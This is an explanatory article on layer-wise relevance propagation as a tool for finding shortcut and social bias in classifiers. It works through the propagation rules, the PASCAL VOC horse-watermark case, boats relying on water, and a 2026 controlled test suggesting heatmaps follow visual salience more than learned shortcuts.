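# Layer-wise relevance propagation as a way to detect bias in image, text and drug discovery models

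## How layer-wise relevance propagation works and what counts as bias

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is a method for explaining individual predictions of machine learning models, chiefly neural networks. It starts from the score that a model gives to an answer, such as "horse", and passes that score backwards through the model, layer by layer, until each input has a share of it. The inputs can be the pixels of a photograph, the words of a text or the atoms of a molecule. An input's share is called its relevance, and a heatmap shows these shares on the photograph, text or molecule. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced the method for image classifiers in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*.

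Researchers have since used LRP to look for bias, which here means reliance on a feature that should not decide the answer. In the best-known report, a model recognised horses by a copyright watermark on the photographs. Researchers disagree about how much LRP heatmaps reveal, partly because the method's arithmetic allows several different heatmaps for the same prediction.

### Classifiers, test accuracy and Clever Hans

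A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns a score for each possible answer. The scores depend on the input and on adjustable numbers called weights. The image network VGG-16 has 138 million weights, according to *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks* by Samek, Arras and colleagues. In training, a computer runs the function on labelled examples and gradually adjusts the weights so that the scores agree better with the labels.

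Developers then measure accuracy on test examples that they kept out of training. This exposes a model that has merely memorised its training pictures, but not one that has picked up a peculiarity of the whole collection, because training and test pictures usually come from the same source, such as the same photographers or scanners. If every horse photograph in a collection carried a watermark and no other photograph did, a model that recognises horses and a model that recognises watermarks would both score 100 per cent, and testing them on more pictures from that collection would not reveal the difference.

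The watermark in this example is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the collected data but not in general. It is also an artifact, a trace of how the data were made. Testing a model on every possible variation of its input could in principle reveal that it relies on a shortcut. But Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) argue in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* that this would require impractically many tests, and that real test sets are often small and unrepresentative. They propose examining what each individual decision is based on.

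Clever Hans was a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic, tapping out the answers with a hoof. In 1907 the psychologist Oskar Pfungst found that Hans was watching the people in front of him, who unknowingly changed their posture slightly when the taps reached the right number. Pfungst established this by changing the conditions and checking how the answers changed. Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or was out of the horse's sight. Counting correct answers alone would not have revealed the problem. Researchers now speak of Clever Hans behaviour when a model gets the right answers using a shortcut.

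### The equation and the conservation property

For a linear model there is little to argue about. The score is a weighted sum,

$$f(x) = \sum_i w_i x_i + b,$$

so input $i$ contributes $w_i x_i$. The constant $b$ is the bias term, which belongs to no input and has nothing to do with bias in the sense of this subject. The contribution $w_i x_i$ differs from the weight $w_i$ alone. The weight measures how fast the score would change if the input changed, and in a linear model it is the same for every picture; the contribution is zero wherever the feature is absent. Samek and colleagues draw this line between LRP and the older sensitivity analysis, which reports rates of change.

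A neural network stacks many such sums in layers. Neuron $j$ in one layer takes the activations $a_i$ of the neurons below it, forms the total $z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j$, and passes on $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_j)$, which equals $z_j$ if that is positive and zero otherwise. LRP carries the idea of a contribution through all the layers. It sets the relevance of the output neuron equal to the score, usually before the last step that turns scores into probabilities, and then works downwards with

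$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j .$$

Layer-wise relevance propagation takes the relevance $R_j$ already assigned to neuron $j$ and divides it among the neurons in the layer below, in proportion to what each contributed to $z_j$. The relevance of neuron $i$ is the sum of the shares it receives from all the neurons it feeds. Repeating this step down to the first layer gives every pixel its relevance. Positive relevance counts as evidence for the answer, and negative relevance counts as evidence against it.

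If there are no bias terms, each neuron hands down exactly as much as it received, so the total is the same in every layer:

$$\sum_i R_i = \sum_j R_j = \dots = f(x).$$

This is the conservation property. In an example from *Covid-19 detection using chest X-rays*, a neuron with a relevance of 10 may pass 5, 2 and 3 to the three neurons below it, but not 5, 2 and 4. Because the shares add up, one can sum them over any region, such as the corner with the watermark, to find how much of the score came from there.

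Bias terms take a cut. Under the equation above, the inputs of neuron $j$ together receive only

$$R_j\left(1 - \frac{b_j}{z_j}\right).$$

Suppose two inputs contribute 1 each and the bias term is 2. The total is 4, so half of the neuron's relevance stays with the bias term instead of reaching the pixels. A negative bias term increases the relevance passed down. With contributions of 3 and 3 and a bias term of −2, the total is again 4, but the inputs receive a relevance of 6. Bach and colleagues mention that one can spread the leftover amount over the inputs. Otherwise, the heatmap accounts for the score only approximately.

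Conservation also does not guarantee a meaningful explanation. Bach and colleagues defined LRP as a set of constraints, not as an algorithm, and showed with a counterexample that the constraints do not determine a unique answer. A linear model's score can be divided among its inputs in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. The shares add up to the score, but they all have the same sign as the score, so if the "horse" score is positive, a feature that lowers it appears as evidence for a horse. LRP therefore needs propagation rules to specify the formula.

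### The propagation rules

The equation above is the basic rule, LRP-0. It follows the network's function closely and treats positive and negative contributions alike, but it works poorly when contributions nearly cancel. If one input contributes 10 and another −9.9, the total is 0.1, and a neuron with a relevance of 1 passes 100 to one input and −99 to the other. In a deep network, these swings accumulate and make the heatmap noisy. Samek and colleagues suggest using LRP-0 only for simple functions, such as the top few layers.

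LRP-ε adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as the total:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(z_j)}\, R_j .$$

The constant ε keeps the ratio from becoming too large when its denominator is close to zero. It also absorbs some of the relevance, or nearly all of it if ε is very large. The loss is greatest at neurons whose inputs were weak or contradictory, so the heatmap becomes sparser and its total falls below the model's score.

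LRP-γ, which Samek and colleagues credit to Montavon, Binder and colleagues (2019), in *Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, gives extra weight to positive contributions. Writing $w^+$ for a weight if it is positive and zero if it is not, the rule is

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i (w_{ij} + \gamma w_{ij}^+)}{\sum_{k} a_k (w_{kj} + \gamma w_{kj}^+)}\, R_j ,$$

where the sum in the denominator takes in the bias term too. It suits the lower layers of image networks. There it is hard to say whether any one pixel helped or hurt, and a preference for positive contributions gives relevance to groups of neighbouring pixels together.

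LRP-αβ keeps the two kinds of evidence apart. With $z_{ij} = a_i w_{ij}$, and the superscripts marking the positive and negative parts,

$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha \frac{z_{ij}^+}{\sum_k z_{kj}^+} - \beta \frac{z_{ij}^-}{\sum_k z_{kj}^-} \right) R_j , \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1 .$$

Bach and colleagues wrote the second term with a plus sign and required α + β = 1; the two conventions agree in the common case α = 1, β = 0. Montavon, Samek and Müller, in *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (2017), interpret the formula as sending relevance to the neurons that excited neuron $j$ and "counter-relevance" to those that inhibited it. Setting β to zero removes the counter-relevance, so the heatmap has no negative values. LRP-γ approaches this rule as γ grows.

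In practice, people mix rules within one network. *Noise-trained deep neural networks effectively predict human vision* describes a 19-layer image network with LRP-0 in the top five layers, LRP-ε with ε = 0.25 in the middle, LRP-γ with γ = 0.05 lower down, and a special rule for the first layer, where pixel values can be negative. Part of the justification for such mixtures comes from deep Taylor decomposition, a framework that treats each neuron's relevance as a simple function of the activations below it and approximates that function around a reference point. LRP-0, LRP-ε and LRP-γ each correspond to a different reference point, and so does LRP-αβ, but only when α = 1 and β = 0. The reference point of LRP-0 has all activations at zero, which is far from any real picture, while those of LRP-ε and LRP-γ are closer to the data.

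This gives the rules a meaning, but the user still has to choose among them. Samek and colleagues base this choice on experience. LRP-ε worked well on a text classifier. LRP-αβ with α = 1 and β = 0 was not selective enough on typical image classifiers, but it did best on a network that answers questions about pictures. They also acknowledge that there is no commonly accepted mathematical definition of an explanation in the field.

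### A network with two inputs

A very small network is enough to show what the choice does. Let $x_1 = 1$ mean that the object, a horse, is in the picture and $x_2 = 1$ that the watermark is. The picture contains both, and the network has two hidden neurons and no bias terms:

$$h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2) = 2, \qquad h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(-x_1 + 3x_2) = 2, \qquad f = h_1 + h_2 = 4 .$$

Each hidden neuron supplied half of the output, so each starts with a relevance of 2. The inputs contributed equally to $h_1$, which therefore hands 1 to the object and 1 to the watermark. At $h_2$ the object contributed −1 and the watermark 3, for a total of 2. LRP-0 hands −1 to the object and 3 to the watermark. Added up, the object gets 0 and the watermark gets 4. (Multiplying each input by the gradient of the output gives the same two numbers.)

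LRP-αβ with α = 1 and β = 0 changes only the step at $h_2$. The object's contribution there was negative, so the rule excludes it and assigns all 2 units of relevance to the watermark. This brings the total relevance to 1 for the object and 3 for the watermark. The table also includes the other two rules and compares all of them with an intervention test, which removes the feature from the image and measures how far the output falls.

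| | Object | Watermark | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP-0 | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| LRP-ε, ε = 0.25 | 0 | 3.35 | 3.35 |
| LRP-γ, γ = 1 | 0.6 | 3.4 | 4 |
| LRP-αβ, α = 1, β = 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Fall in output when the feature goes | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The choice of propagation rule therefore changes what the heatmap suggests about the network. Someone reading the LRP-0 heatmap correctly would conclude that the network ignores the horse, while someone reading the αβ heatmap correctly would credit the horse with a quarter of the score. But the network does not ignore the horse in general, since a picture with the horse and no watermark scores 1 and an empty picture scores 0.

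Relevance also doesn't have to equal the effect of removing an input. Removing the watermark lowers the output from 4 to 1, a fall of 3. The αβ rule happens to assign the watermark 3, but it also assigns 1 to the object, whose removal changes nothing. LRP-0 matches the effect of removal for the object but not for the watermark. No rule that conserves the score could match both, because the two falls add up to 3 and the score is 4. They add up to less than the score because $h_2$ cannot go below zero. Removing the watermark subtracts 3 from this neuron's total, which was only 2, so its activation falls by only 2. Occlusion methods measure the effect of removal, but LRP does not, so a heatmap alone is not a prediction of what an intervention test will find.

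### Which models the method covers

Bach and colleagues developed LRP for both neural networks and an older kind of image model that includes Fisher vector classifiers. A Fisher vector classifier describes an image by how its small patches deviate from a statistical model of typical patches, then feeds this description to a simple classifier. A convolutional network slides small filters across an image, so it can detect the same pattern anywhere. A recurrent network reads a sequence, such as a sentence, one element at a time and carries an internal state forward. The common versions multiply signals together, so LRP needs an extra rule to handle them.

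*Intelligent Health Care* describes a deep belief network as a stack of two-layer probabilistic models in which the hidden layer of one serves as the visible layer of the next. Software can convert a deep belief network used as a classifier into an ordinary neural network, as *A brief survey on deep belief networks* (2014) shows for one toolbox, and the usual LRP rules can then be applied to its layers. Grafiati's bibliography, *Journal articles on the topic 'Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP)'*, lists work by Neha Ahlawat (2025) that used LRP with belief networks that classify cancer from brain, breast and bone scans. Transformers, the design behind current language models, have also needed their own rules. They let every word draw on every other word, with weights that the model recalculates for each text. The developers' page, Fraunhofer HHI's *Layer-wise Relevance Propagation*, also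 lists methods for detecting outliers and for clustering.

When LRP is applied to different kinds of model, some of the difference between their heatmaps may come from the propagation rules. Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP-αβ for the neural networks. For the Fisher vector classifier, they used LRP-ε at the top and, for the image patches, a "flat" rule that spreads relevance evenly.

### Shortcuts, confounders, suppressors and social bias

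A model can lean on an irrelevant-looking feature for different reasons, and the reasons call for different responses.

Many shortcuts are confounders, features linked to the label through a common cause. Suppose a data set combines chest X-rays from two hospitals, one of which treats mostly patients with the disease and prints a mark on its images. The hospital accounts for both the mark and the high rate of disease. The mark therefore predicts the label in this data set, but it is not a sign of disease and will stop predicting the label in images from a third hospital.

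A suppressor is an input that doesn't predict the label itself but that the model uses to subtract noise from an input that does. Suppose one input is a signal plus the brightness of the room, $x_1 = s + n$, and another is a patch of blank wall that shows only the brightness, $x_2 = n$. The best model is $x_1 - x_2 = s$. With $s = 2$ and $n = 3$, the inputs are 5 and 3 and the score is 2, and LRP-0 assigns 5 to the first input and −3 to the second. The wall therefore gets strong relevance although its brightness carries no information about the label. Removing it raises the score from 2 to 5, so an intervention test would also show that the model uses it. Someone looking at the heatmap might well report a shortcut, try to correct the model, and make it worse. The αβ rule with β = 0 assigns the wall zero relevance, which avoids the false alarm but also hides the model's dependence on the wall.

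A model shows social bias when it relies on an attribute such as gender, age or social status that should not decide the answer. Samek and colleagues call explanations "a direct way to check" that a model does not use such features. That is plausible when the attribute is a column in a table, but harder to accept for a photograph or a job application, where gender has no single location and can reach the model through hair, clothing or choice of words, each with a little relevance. Social bias also differs from a shortcut, which is a mistake because it fails on new data. A social attribute may keep predicting the recorded label well, for instance where past employers preferred men, and relying on it would still be wrong. High accuracy on new data can therefore rule out a shortcut but not social bias.

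### Five questions for every case

Reports that LRP has found a bias can rest on anything from one striking picture to a series of experiments. Readers can ask the same five questions about each report.

1. Did the heatmap fall on a suspect feature?
2. Does that feature predict the label in the data?
3. Does an intervention test change the output?
4. Does the heatmap differ for a model that does not use the feature?
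5. Does correcting the model help on new data?

Most reports begin by showing that relevance falls on the suspect region, and it is better to measure this than to judge it by eye. Heatmap colours can mislead because the usual practice is to divide each value by the largest one in the same picture, so weak evidence in one picture can look as bright as strong evidence in another. Bach and colleagues warn that when a picture contains nothing the classifier was trained to detect, this scaling can bring out values that would otherwise look like noise. They suggest scaling across a set of images instead. The share of relevance inside the suspect region is easier to compare, provided the report also names the propagation rule.

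Checking a feature against the labels requires only a count, not an explanation method, but someone has to record which examples contain the feature. The count separates shortcuts from suppressors, which an intervention test cannot do. The intervention test shows whether the model responds to the feature, regardless of how the feature relates to the labels in the data. However, cutting out a watermark leaves a hole or a smooth patch, and the model may be reacting to that. Pasting the watermark into pictures of something else is a useful second test. If the score for "horse" jumps when the watermark is added to a picture of a car, a hole is unlikely to explain the increase.

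The comparison with another model controls for salience, the tendency of bright or sharp-edged parts of an image to stand out whatever the model has learned. A watermark has high contrast and might attract relevance in any network. In an early experiment, Bach and colleagues trained a classifier to detect polygons, with circles among the negative examples, and computed heatmaps of pictures that contained both shapes. Pixels near polygons had positive relevance, pixels near circles had weakly negative relevance, and the empty background was close to zero. Edges alone can't produce opposite signs for two kinds of outline, so the heatmap did reflect what the classifier had learned. But they didn't compute heatmaps for a second classifier that had learned to disregard one of the shapes, which is the kind of comparison needed to support a claim about a watermark.

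The most demanding test is to correct the model and measure its accuracy on new examples. These have to come from a source where the shortcut does not hold, such as another hospital or photographer. The shortcut still works on new examples from the same collection, so a corrected model may even lose accuracy there by no longer using it.

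## The horse photographs with a copyright watermark

PASCAL VOC 2007 contains 9,963 photographs labelled with twenty kinds of object, including horses. Research groups used it for years to test their image classifiers. In *Analyzing Classifiers*, Bach, Montavon and colleagues (2015) applied LRP to two such classifiers and found that one relied on a copyright watermark to recognise horses. The first author, Sebastian Bach, now publishes as Sebastian Lapuschkin, and he and his colleagues tested the case further in 2019.

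The biased model was a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of model. The neural network in the same comparison did not use the watermark. Retellings can obscure this. For example, *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019) attributes the behaviour to "the winning method of the PASCAL VOC competition", which a reader today could easily take for a neural network.

### Two classifiers with nearly the same score on horses

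Only the last step of the Fisher vector classifier is trained on the labels. The classifier first shrinks the photograph to at most 480 pixels on its longer side, turns it grey, and describes tens of thousands of small overlapping patches by the edges in them. It then records how the patches deviate from a 256-component statistical model of typical patches. It does this for the whole picture and for each of seven parts (three strips and four quarters), and joins the results into a list of roughly 330,000 numbers. Finally, twenty linear classifiers, one for each kind of object, each compute a weighted sum of that list.

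The model was a convolutional neural network that had already learned to sort images from ImageNet, a far larger collection than PASCAL, into 1,000 categories. It then received twenty new outputs and further training on PASCAL photographs, a process known as fine-tuning.

They compared the models by average precision. To compute it for horses, one ranks all the test photographs by their "horse" score. For each photograph that contains a horse, one calculates the share of horse photographs in the list down to and including that one. Average precision is the mean of these shares, and a perfect ranking gets 100 per cent.

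| Average precision (%) | Fisher vector | Neural network | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 80.45 | 81.60 | 1.15 |
| Boat | 70.88 | 77.20 | 6.32 |
| Sheep | 49.58 | 74.04 | 24.46 |
| Sofa | 49.31 | 49.48 | 0.17 |
| Mean of all twenty | 59.99 | 72.12 | 12.13 |

On these figures, the two models recognised horses about equally well, although the network was much better overall. The unusually small gap for horses would not have been a reliable warning sign, because the gap for sofas was even smaller and nobody has reported a watermark in the sofa photographs.

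### What the heatmaps showed

On a horse photograph, LRP placed the neural network's relevance on the horse and rider. For the Fisher vector classifier, almost all the relevance was in the bottom left corner, which contained a copyright notice. A search of the collection then found similar watermarks in about 20 per cent of the photographs containing horses, always at the bottom or bottom left. The marked pictures came from one horse-themed image site. PASCAL's organisers had gathered their photographs automatically from Flickr, as *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* explains. Neither they nor the competitors noticed the watermarks, and Lapuschkin and colleagues suggest this is because people checking such pictures look at the horse.

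By this account, the heatmap came before the search for watermarks, so it revealed the error and did not merely illustrate a known one. *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* adds that in the extreme case a single test image is enough, though that image has to contain the watermark. If a fifth of the horse photographs carry the mark, someone who inspects one at random has a 20 per cent chance of seeing it, and someone who inspects ten has a chance of about 89 per cent. The person also has to recognise a highlighted corner of the heatmap as a problem and not dismiss it as noise.

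Bach and colleagues checked whether the example was typical by averaging the heatmaps of 47 to 177 photographs for each class and model. For horses, the Fisher vector model's average heatmap was hot at the bottom and in the bottom left corner, while the network's was hot around the middle, where the animals usually are.

The watermark alone cannot account for the score of 80.45. A classifier that responded only to the watermark would find at most a fifth of the horses and rank the rest no better than chance. Many of the remaining photographs came from show-jumping events, and in those the Fisher vector classifier put much of its relevance on the hurdles. It therefore recognised some of the horse photographs by the watermark, others by the hurdles, and others by the horse and rider.

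The paper describes the watermark as distinctive to horse pictures but gives its frequency only among photographs with horses. How well the watermark predicts the label also depends on how many photographs without horses carry a similar mark.

### Removing and adding the watermark

Editing the watermark out of a horse photograph stopped the Fisher vector classifier from recognising the horse. The relevance in the corner vanished, and the rest of the heatmap stayed the same. The neural network still recognised the horse, with practically the same output and heatmap. The network's stable output makes it less likely that the Fisher vector classifier failed because of the retouching itself rather than the loss of the watermark.

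For the reverse test, Lapuschkin and colleagues made a picture of a sports car on a lush green meadow. The Fisher vector classifier for horses correctly rejected it, but detected a horse once they pasted in the watermark. They describe this as a change from "car" to "horse", but each kind of object has its own classifier, and their appendix documents that the horse classifier's output changed from negative to positive. Horses often stand on grass, so the meadow may have brought the picture close to the threshold before they added the watermark. The same car on a city street would have been a harder test.

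Together, the two papers show these edits on at most two horse photographs and one car photograph. These examples prove that the watermark can determine the model's answer, but they are far too few to estimate how often it does.

The 2019 paper includes one check over the whole horse class. It splits the horse photographs in the test set into those with and without the watermark, and compares each model's recall, the share of the horses that it finds, on the two groups. The Fisher vector classifier's recall was considerably higher on the watermarked photographs, while the network's was about the same on both. The paper shows these results in a plot and gives no numbers in the text.

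This check compares different photographs instead of editing the same ones, so something other than the watermark could explain the result. The watermarked pictures all come from one site and might show horses more clearly. The network's steady recall is evidence against that, but the paper's results on hurdles are a reason for caution. Both models found more of the horses in pictures with hurdles, yet only the Fisher vector heatmaps had relevance on the hurdles. The paper attributes the network's improvement to the pose, since photographers tend to catch a jumping horse from the front, in mid-air. The network's relevance was on the horse and the rider's knees.

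Bach and colleagues also tested the Fisher vector heatmaps across all twenty classes. For each of the 5,774 correct detections, they replaced the photograph's patch descriptions with random but realistic ones, a hundred at a time. The score fell faster when they started with the most relevant patches than when they went in random order, so relevance in these heatmaps does follow what the score depends on. But the test averages over every class and does not isolate the watermark.

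### Boats, water and relevance outside the object

In the boat photographs, LRP placed most of the Fisher vector classifier's relevance on the water. The boats themselves often received negative relevance because they hid the water behind them. A person standing in front of the water also received negative relevance, although people appear in almost a third of the boat photographs. The classifier predicted "aeroplane" instead of "boat" for a shipwreck on dry land. The neural network's heatmap for the same picture, however, showed evidence for a boat along the outline of the wreck. Lapuschkin and colleagues state that removing the background weakens the Fisher vector classifier, but they give no figures.

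PASCAL's labels include a bounding box, a rectangle drawn tightly around each object, and this made it possible to measure reliance on the surroundings. The authors defined the outside-inside relevance ratio as

$$\mu = \frac{\bar{R}_{\text{outside}}}{\bar{R}_{\text{inside}}} ,$$

where the top is the average relevance of a pixel outside the boxes and the bottom is the average for a pixel inside them. Only pixels with positive relevance count, and the authors average the ratio again over all the photographs of a class. A high value means that the model relies heavily on the surroundings.

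The Fisher vector classifier generally had higher ratios than the network. Its ratios were highest for boats and aeroplanes, which are surrounded by water and sky. The network's ratios were highest for chairs, dining tables and sofas, which appear in the same photograph so often that both models had difficulty separating their features.

The paper does not single out horses among its classes, perhaps because the ratio of average relevance outside the object's box to average relevance inside it can easily miss a small artifact. Suppose a photograph has 100,000 pixels, all with positive relevance, and the horse's box covers 40,000 of them. Outside the box, a watermark covers 1,000 pixels and holds half of the total relevance, while the box holds 40 per cent and the remaining background 10 per cent. The 60,000 pixels outside the box then hold 60 per cent of the relevance and the 40,000 inside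 hold 40 per cent, so the ratio is exactly 1, the same as for a model that spreads its relevance evenly over the picture. Averaging over all horse photographs would weaken the signal further, because four fifths of them have no watermark. The ratio is better suited to large backgrounds such as water.

A low ratio does not guarantee a sound strategy either. The Fisher vector classifier had a low ratio for sheep because it relied on the texture of the wool, which lies inside the box, and not on the animal's shape. A later search of the whole collection showed that the network relied on the image borders in some aeroplane pictures, even though aeroplanes were among the classes where it used the least context on average.

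The comparison between the two models is also weaker because they used different propagation rules. The flat rule used for the Fisher vector classifier spreads a patch's relevance evenly over its pixels, so a patch that crosses the edge of a bounding box gives relevance to pixels on both sides, regardless of which part of the patch the model responded to. The difference on boats is too clear in the individual heatmaps to be caused by this, but small differences in the ratio may be.

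Water is also a different sort of shortcut from the watermark, which is purely an artifact of where the pictures came from. Boats float on water outside PASCAL too, so the classifier would still be right about most new photographs of boats but fail on those without water, such as a yacht on a trailer.

### Why the network did not use the watermark

Lapuschkin and colleagues offer several reasons why the Fisher vector classifier relied on the watermark and the neural network did not. The Fisher vector has separate numbers for the bottom left quarter of the picture, and hence separate weights, so the classifier can easily learn that a certain kind of patch matters only there. The training set was also small and not very varied. The neural network, by contrast, had already been trained on ImageNet, whose categories include zebras and sorrel horses, so for PASCAL it mostly had to connect existing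 features to new labels. Bach and colleagues had also suggested that a shallow model uses context to make up for its lack of depth, and that training on many categories at once favours the parts of natural objects over details such as copyright text.

All of this is plausible, but Bach and colleagues did not retrain either model with one of these differences removed, and the models also differed in other ways. The Fisher vector classifier was trained on the 2007 photographs, while the network was fine-tuned on those of the 2012 edition. If fewer of the 2012 horses carried the watermark, the network had less opportunity to learn it. The network also received less detailed images. Each photograph was shrunk to 256 pixels on its longer side, compared with up to 480 for the other model, and then cropped to the central 227 by 227 pixels. Bach and colleagues cite the low resolution to explain why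 the network did not use the texture of wool, and small lettering near an edge would suffer at least as much. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether neural networks in general are safe from this shortcut.

### Later reports of the same watermark

In *How Much Can I Trust You?*, Bykov, Müller and colleagues (2020) trained a VGG-16 network on the 2007 photographs and found relevance on the watermark. Their aim was to measure how certain a heatmap is. VGG-16 has dropout layers, which switch off randomly chosen neurons during training. Leaving dropout on after training produces a slightly different network at each run. They computed an LRP heatmap for each of many such variants, then took the 5th percentile of each pixel's relevance. If that value is positive, the pixel has positive relevance in at least 95 per cent of the variants.

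The watermark passed this strict test, and a follow-up paper, *Explaining Bayesian Neural Networks* (Bykov, Höhne and colleagues, 2021), reported the same result. Both papers describe this as confirming the Clever Hans effect, but the evidence is too weak for that. Each shows two horse photographs, and the variants all come from one trained network, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among 95 independently trained networks. If LRP tended to give relevance to any high-contrast lettering, it would do so in every variant, and taking the 5th percentile would not remove the error. Neither paper removes the watermark to test whether the network still recognizes the horse. Their main contribution is to cast doubt on whether the shortcut is confined to Fisher vectors.

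Liznerski, Ruff and colleagues (2020) studied the horse photographs without LRP in *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification*. Their anomaly detector learns what normal images look like and gives a high score to anything else. They treated ImageNet pictures as normal and the PASCAL horses as anomalous. In several photographs the highest values were on the watermark rather than the horse, and in others they were on bars and fences.

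This model's output is a coarse heatmap, and the anomaly score is the sum of the heatmap's entries. Each entry depends only on a limited region of the photograph, so a high value in the corner is a part of the score that comes from around that corner. Locating it doesn't require a propagation rule, whose choice could be disputed. However, the model had to tell PASCAL horses from ImageNet pictures, which is a different task from telling horses from the other PASCAL photographs. The examples were also picked to illustrate the point, and the watermark was not edited out.

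Klaus-Robert Müller of TU Berlin co-wrote these three papers and both papers on the Fisher vector classifier, so the three are not fully independent of the original finding.

### The five questions

| | Watermark, Fisher vector | Water, Fisher vector | Watermark, VGG-16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the heatmap fall on the feature? | Yes, in examples and in the class average | Yes, in examples, the class average and the ratio | Yes, in two photographs per paper |
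| Does the feature predict the label? | It is on a fifth of the horses; no count for other photographs | Very probably; no count | As for the Fisher vector classifier |
| Does an intervention change the output? | Yes, on at most two horses and one car | Reported without figures | Not tested |
| Does the heatmap differ for a model that does not use it? | Yes, but that model differs in many other ways | Yes, with the same problem | Not tested |
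| Does correcting the model help on new data? | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

There is good evidence that the Fisher vector classifier used the watermark, because pasting the mark in and taking it out both changed the answer. Much less is known about how many of its correct answers depended on the mark. Researchers could find out with little work by editing the watermark out of every marked horse photograph in the test set, pasting it into a few hundred photographs without horses, and counting how many answers change.

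Answering the fourth question requires a second Fisher vector classifier, trained on the same photographs with the watermarks removed. If its heatmaps also highlighted the corner of a watermarked photograph, relevance there would not be evidence of a shortcut. The neural network is a poor substitute because its data, resolution and propagation rule were all different. Without such a control, there is room for doubt about what the heatmaps contributed, and a 2026 experiment challenges the case using controlled comparisons.

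## A controlled test of the watermark finding

A heatmap may highlight a watermark because the model uses it, or because the method highlights bright lettering regardless of what the model has learned. To tell these apart, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues trained the same kind of network on three versions of one photo collection (*Feature salience*, 2026). The watermark predicted the label in only one version, but LRP gave it roughly twice the average relevance in all three. They conclude that salience influences heatmaps far more than what the model has learned does.

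### Three versions of one photo collection

The collection has 4,800 photographs of cats and 4,800 of dogs, each 128 pixels square. The watermark, a light, translucent logo with lettering, is near the top and covers about 12 per cent of the picture. It appears on 80 per cent of the dogs and 20 per cent of the cats in the confounded version, on half of each in the balanced version, and on none in the third version. For each version, 25 small convolutional networks were trained, using five random splits of the data and five random starting points.

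They measured performance by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen dog gets a higher "dog" score than a randomly chosen cat, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training photographs | Tested on confounded | Tested on balanced | Tested on no watermark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.923 | 0.790 | 0.863 |
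| Balanced | 0.887 | 0.886 | 0.892 |
| No watermark | 0.847 | 0.871 | 0.898 |

The networks trained on confounded photographs had learned to rely on the watermark, since their AUROC fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it stopped predicting the label. They did better when none of the test photographs had a watermark, probably because removing it affects every picture alike, whereas a watermark on a cat pushes the prediction toward the wrong label. The networks trained on balanced photographs scored about the same on every test set, which makes them the best control.

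The third group is a less clean control. These networks were trained without the watermark, but it still lowered their AUROC from 0.90 to 0.85 on the confounded photographs. Their heatmaps are therefore likely to show some relevance on the watermark, even though the networks had learned no shortcut.

### Relevance on the watermark

Clark and colleagues made two copies of every test photograph, one with the watermark and one without, and computed heatmaps for both. They took the absolute value of the relevance at each pixel, then divided the average inside the watermark's area by the average over the whole picture. A value of 1 means the two averages were equal. The figures below are averages of their results for cats and dogs.

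| Training photographs | LRP-ε, watermark present | LRP-ε, absent | LRP-αβ, watermark present | LRP-αβ, absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Balanced | 1.7 | 1.1 | 1.7 | 1.0 |
| No watermark | 2.2 | 1.2 | 3.0 | 1.1 |

The watermark got the most relevance from networks trained without it. The first row would stand out if relevance mainly followed what the networks had learned about the label. A simple edge filter, which compares each pixel with its neighbours and has no access to the network, gave 1.7 with the watermark and 1.1 without, the same figures as LRP-ε gave for the balanced networks. Three other feature attribution methods (Integrated Gradients, Gradient SHAP and Deconvolution) gave broadly similar results. *XAI-TRIS* (Clark et al., 2024), an earlier benchmark on artificial images, also found that popular methods often do no better than edge detectors.

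Clark and colleagues then calculated how much of the variation in these values each factor explained. Across all three trainings, the presence of the watermark explained 67 per cent for LRP-ε and 54 per cent for LRP-αβ. The choice between confounded and balanced training explained only 3 per cent for either rule.

The contrast is real, but smaller than the 3 per cent makes it look. An ideal method might give the watermark's area a value of 2 when a confounded network sees the watermark, and 1 in the other three combinations of training and picture. Training would then explain only a third of the variation, because it makes no difference to photographs without the watermark. The 3 per cent should therefore be compared with about 33 per cent, not 100 per cent.

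With LRP-αβ, the watermark raised the value by 1.02 in the confounded networks and 0.72 in the balanced ones, so the rise was about 40 per cent larger where the shortcut existed. With LRP-ε, the rises were 0.75 and 0.64. LRP-αβ was therefore sensitive to the shortcut. But someone inspecting a single model has no balanced network to compare it with, and would see a bright watermark whether or not the shortcut existed.

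### Inverted colours and lightness

The photographs so far used the standard encoding, in which 0 is the darkest value of a colour and 1 the brightest. Clark and colleagues repeated the experiment with this encoding inverted. The inverted photographs contain the same information, and the networks learned the same things from them. The AUROC of the confounded networks again fell, from 0.92 to 0.78.

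This time, adding the watermark lowered the relevance of its area under LRP-ε, even in networks that relied on the watermark, but still raised it under LRP-αβ. Clark and colleagues infer that LRP-ε responds mostly to raw pixel values and LRP-αβ to edges and other structure. Their paper is inconsistent about the LRP-αβ rise, which the results section reports for all three trainings but the discussion mentions only for the confounded and no-watermark networks. If the balanced networks were an exception, LRP-αβ would have distinguished a shortcut from a harmless watermark in this version of the test.

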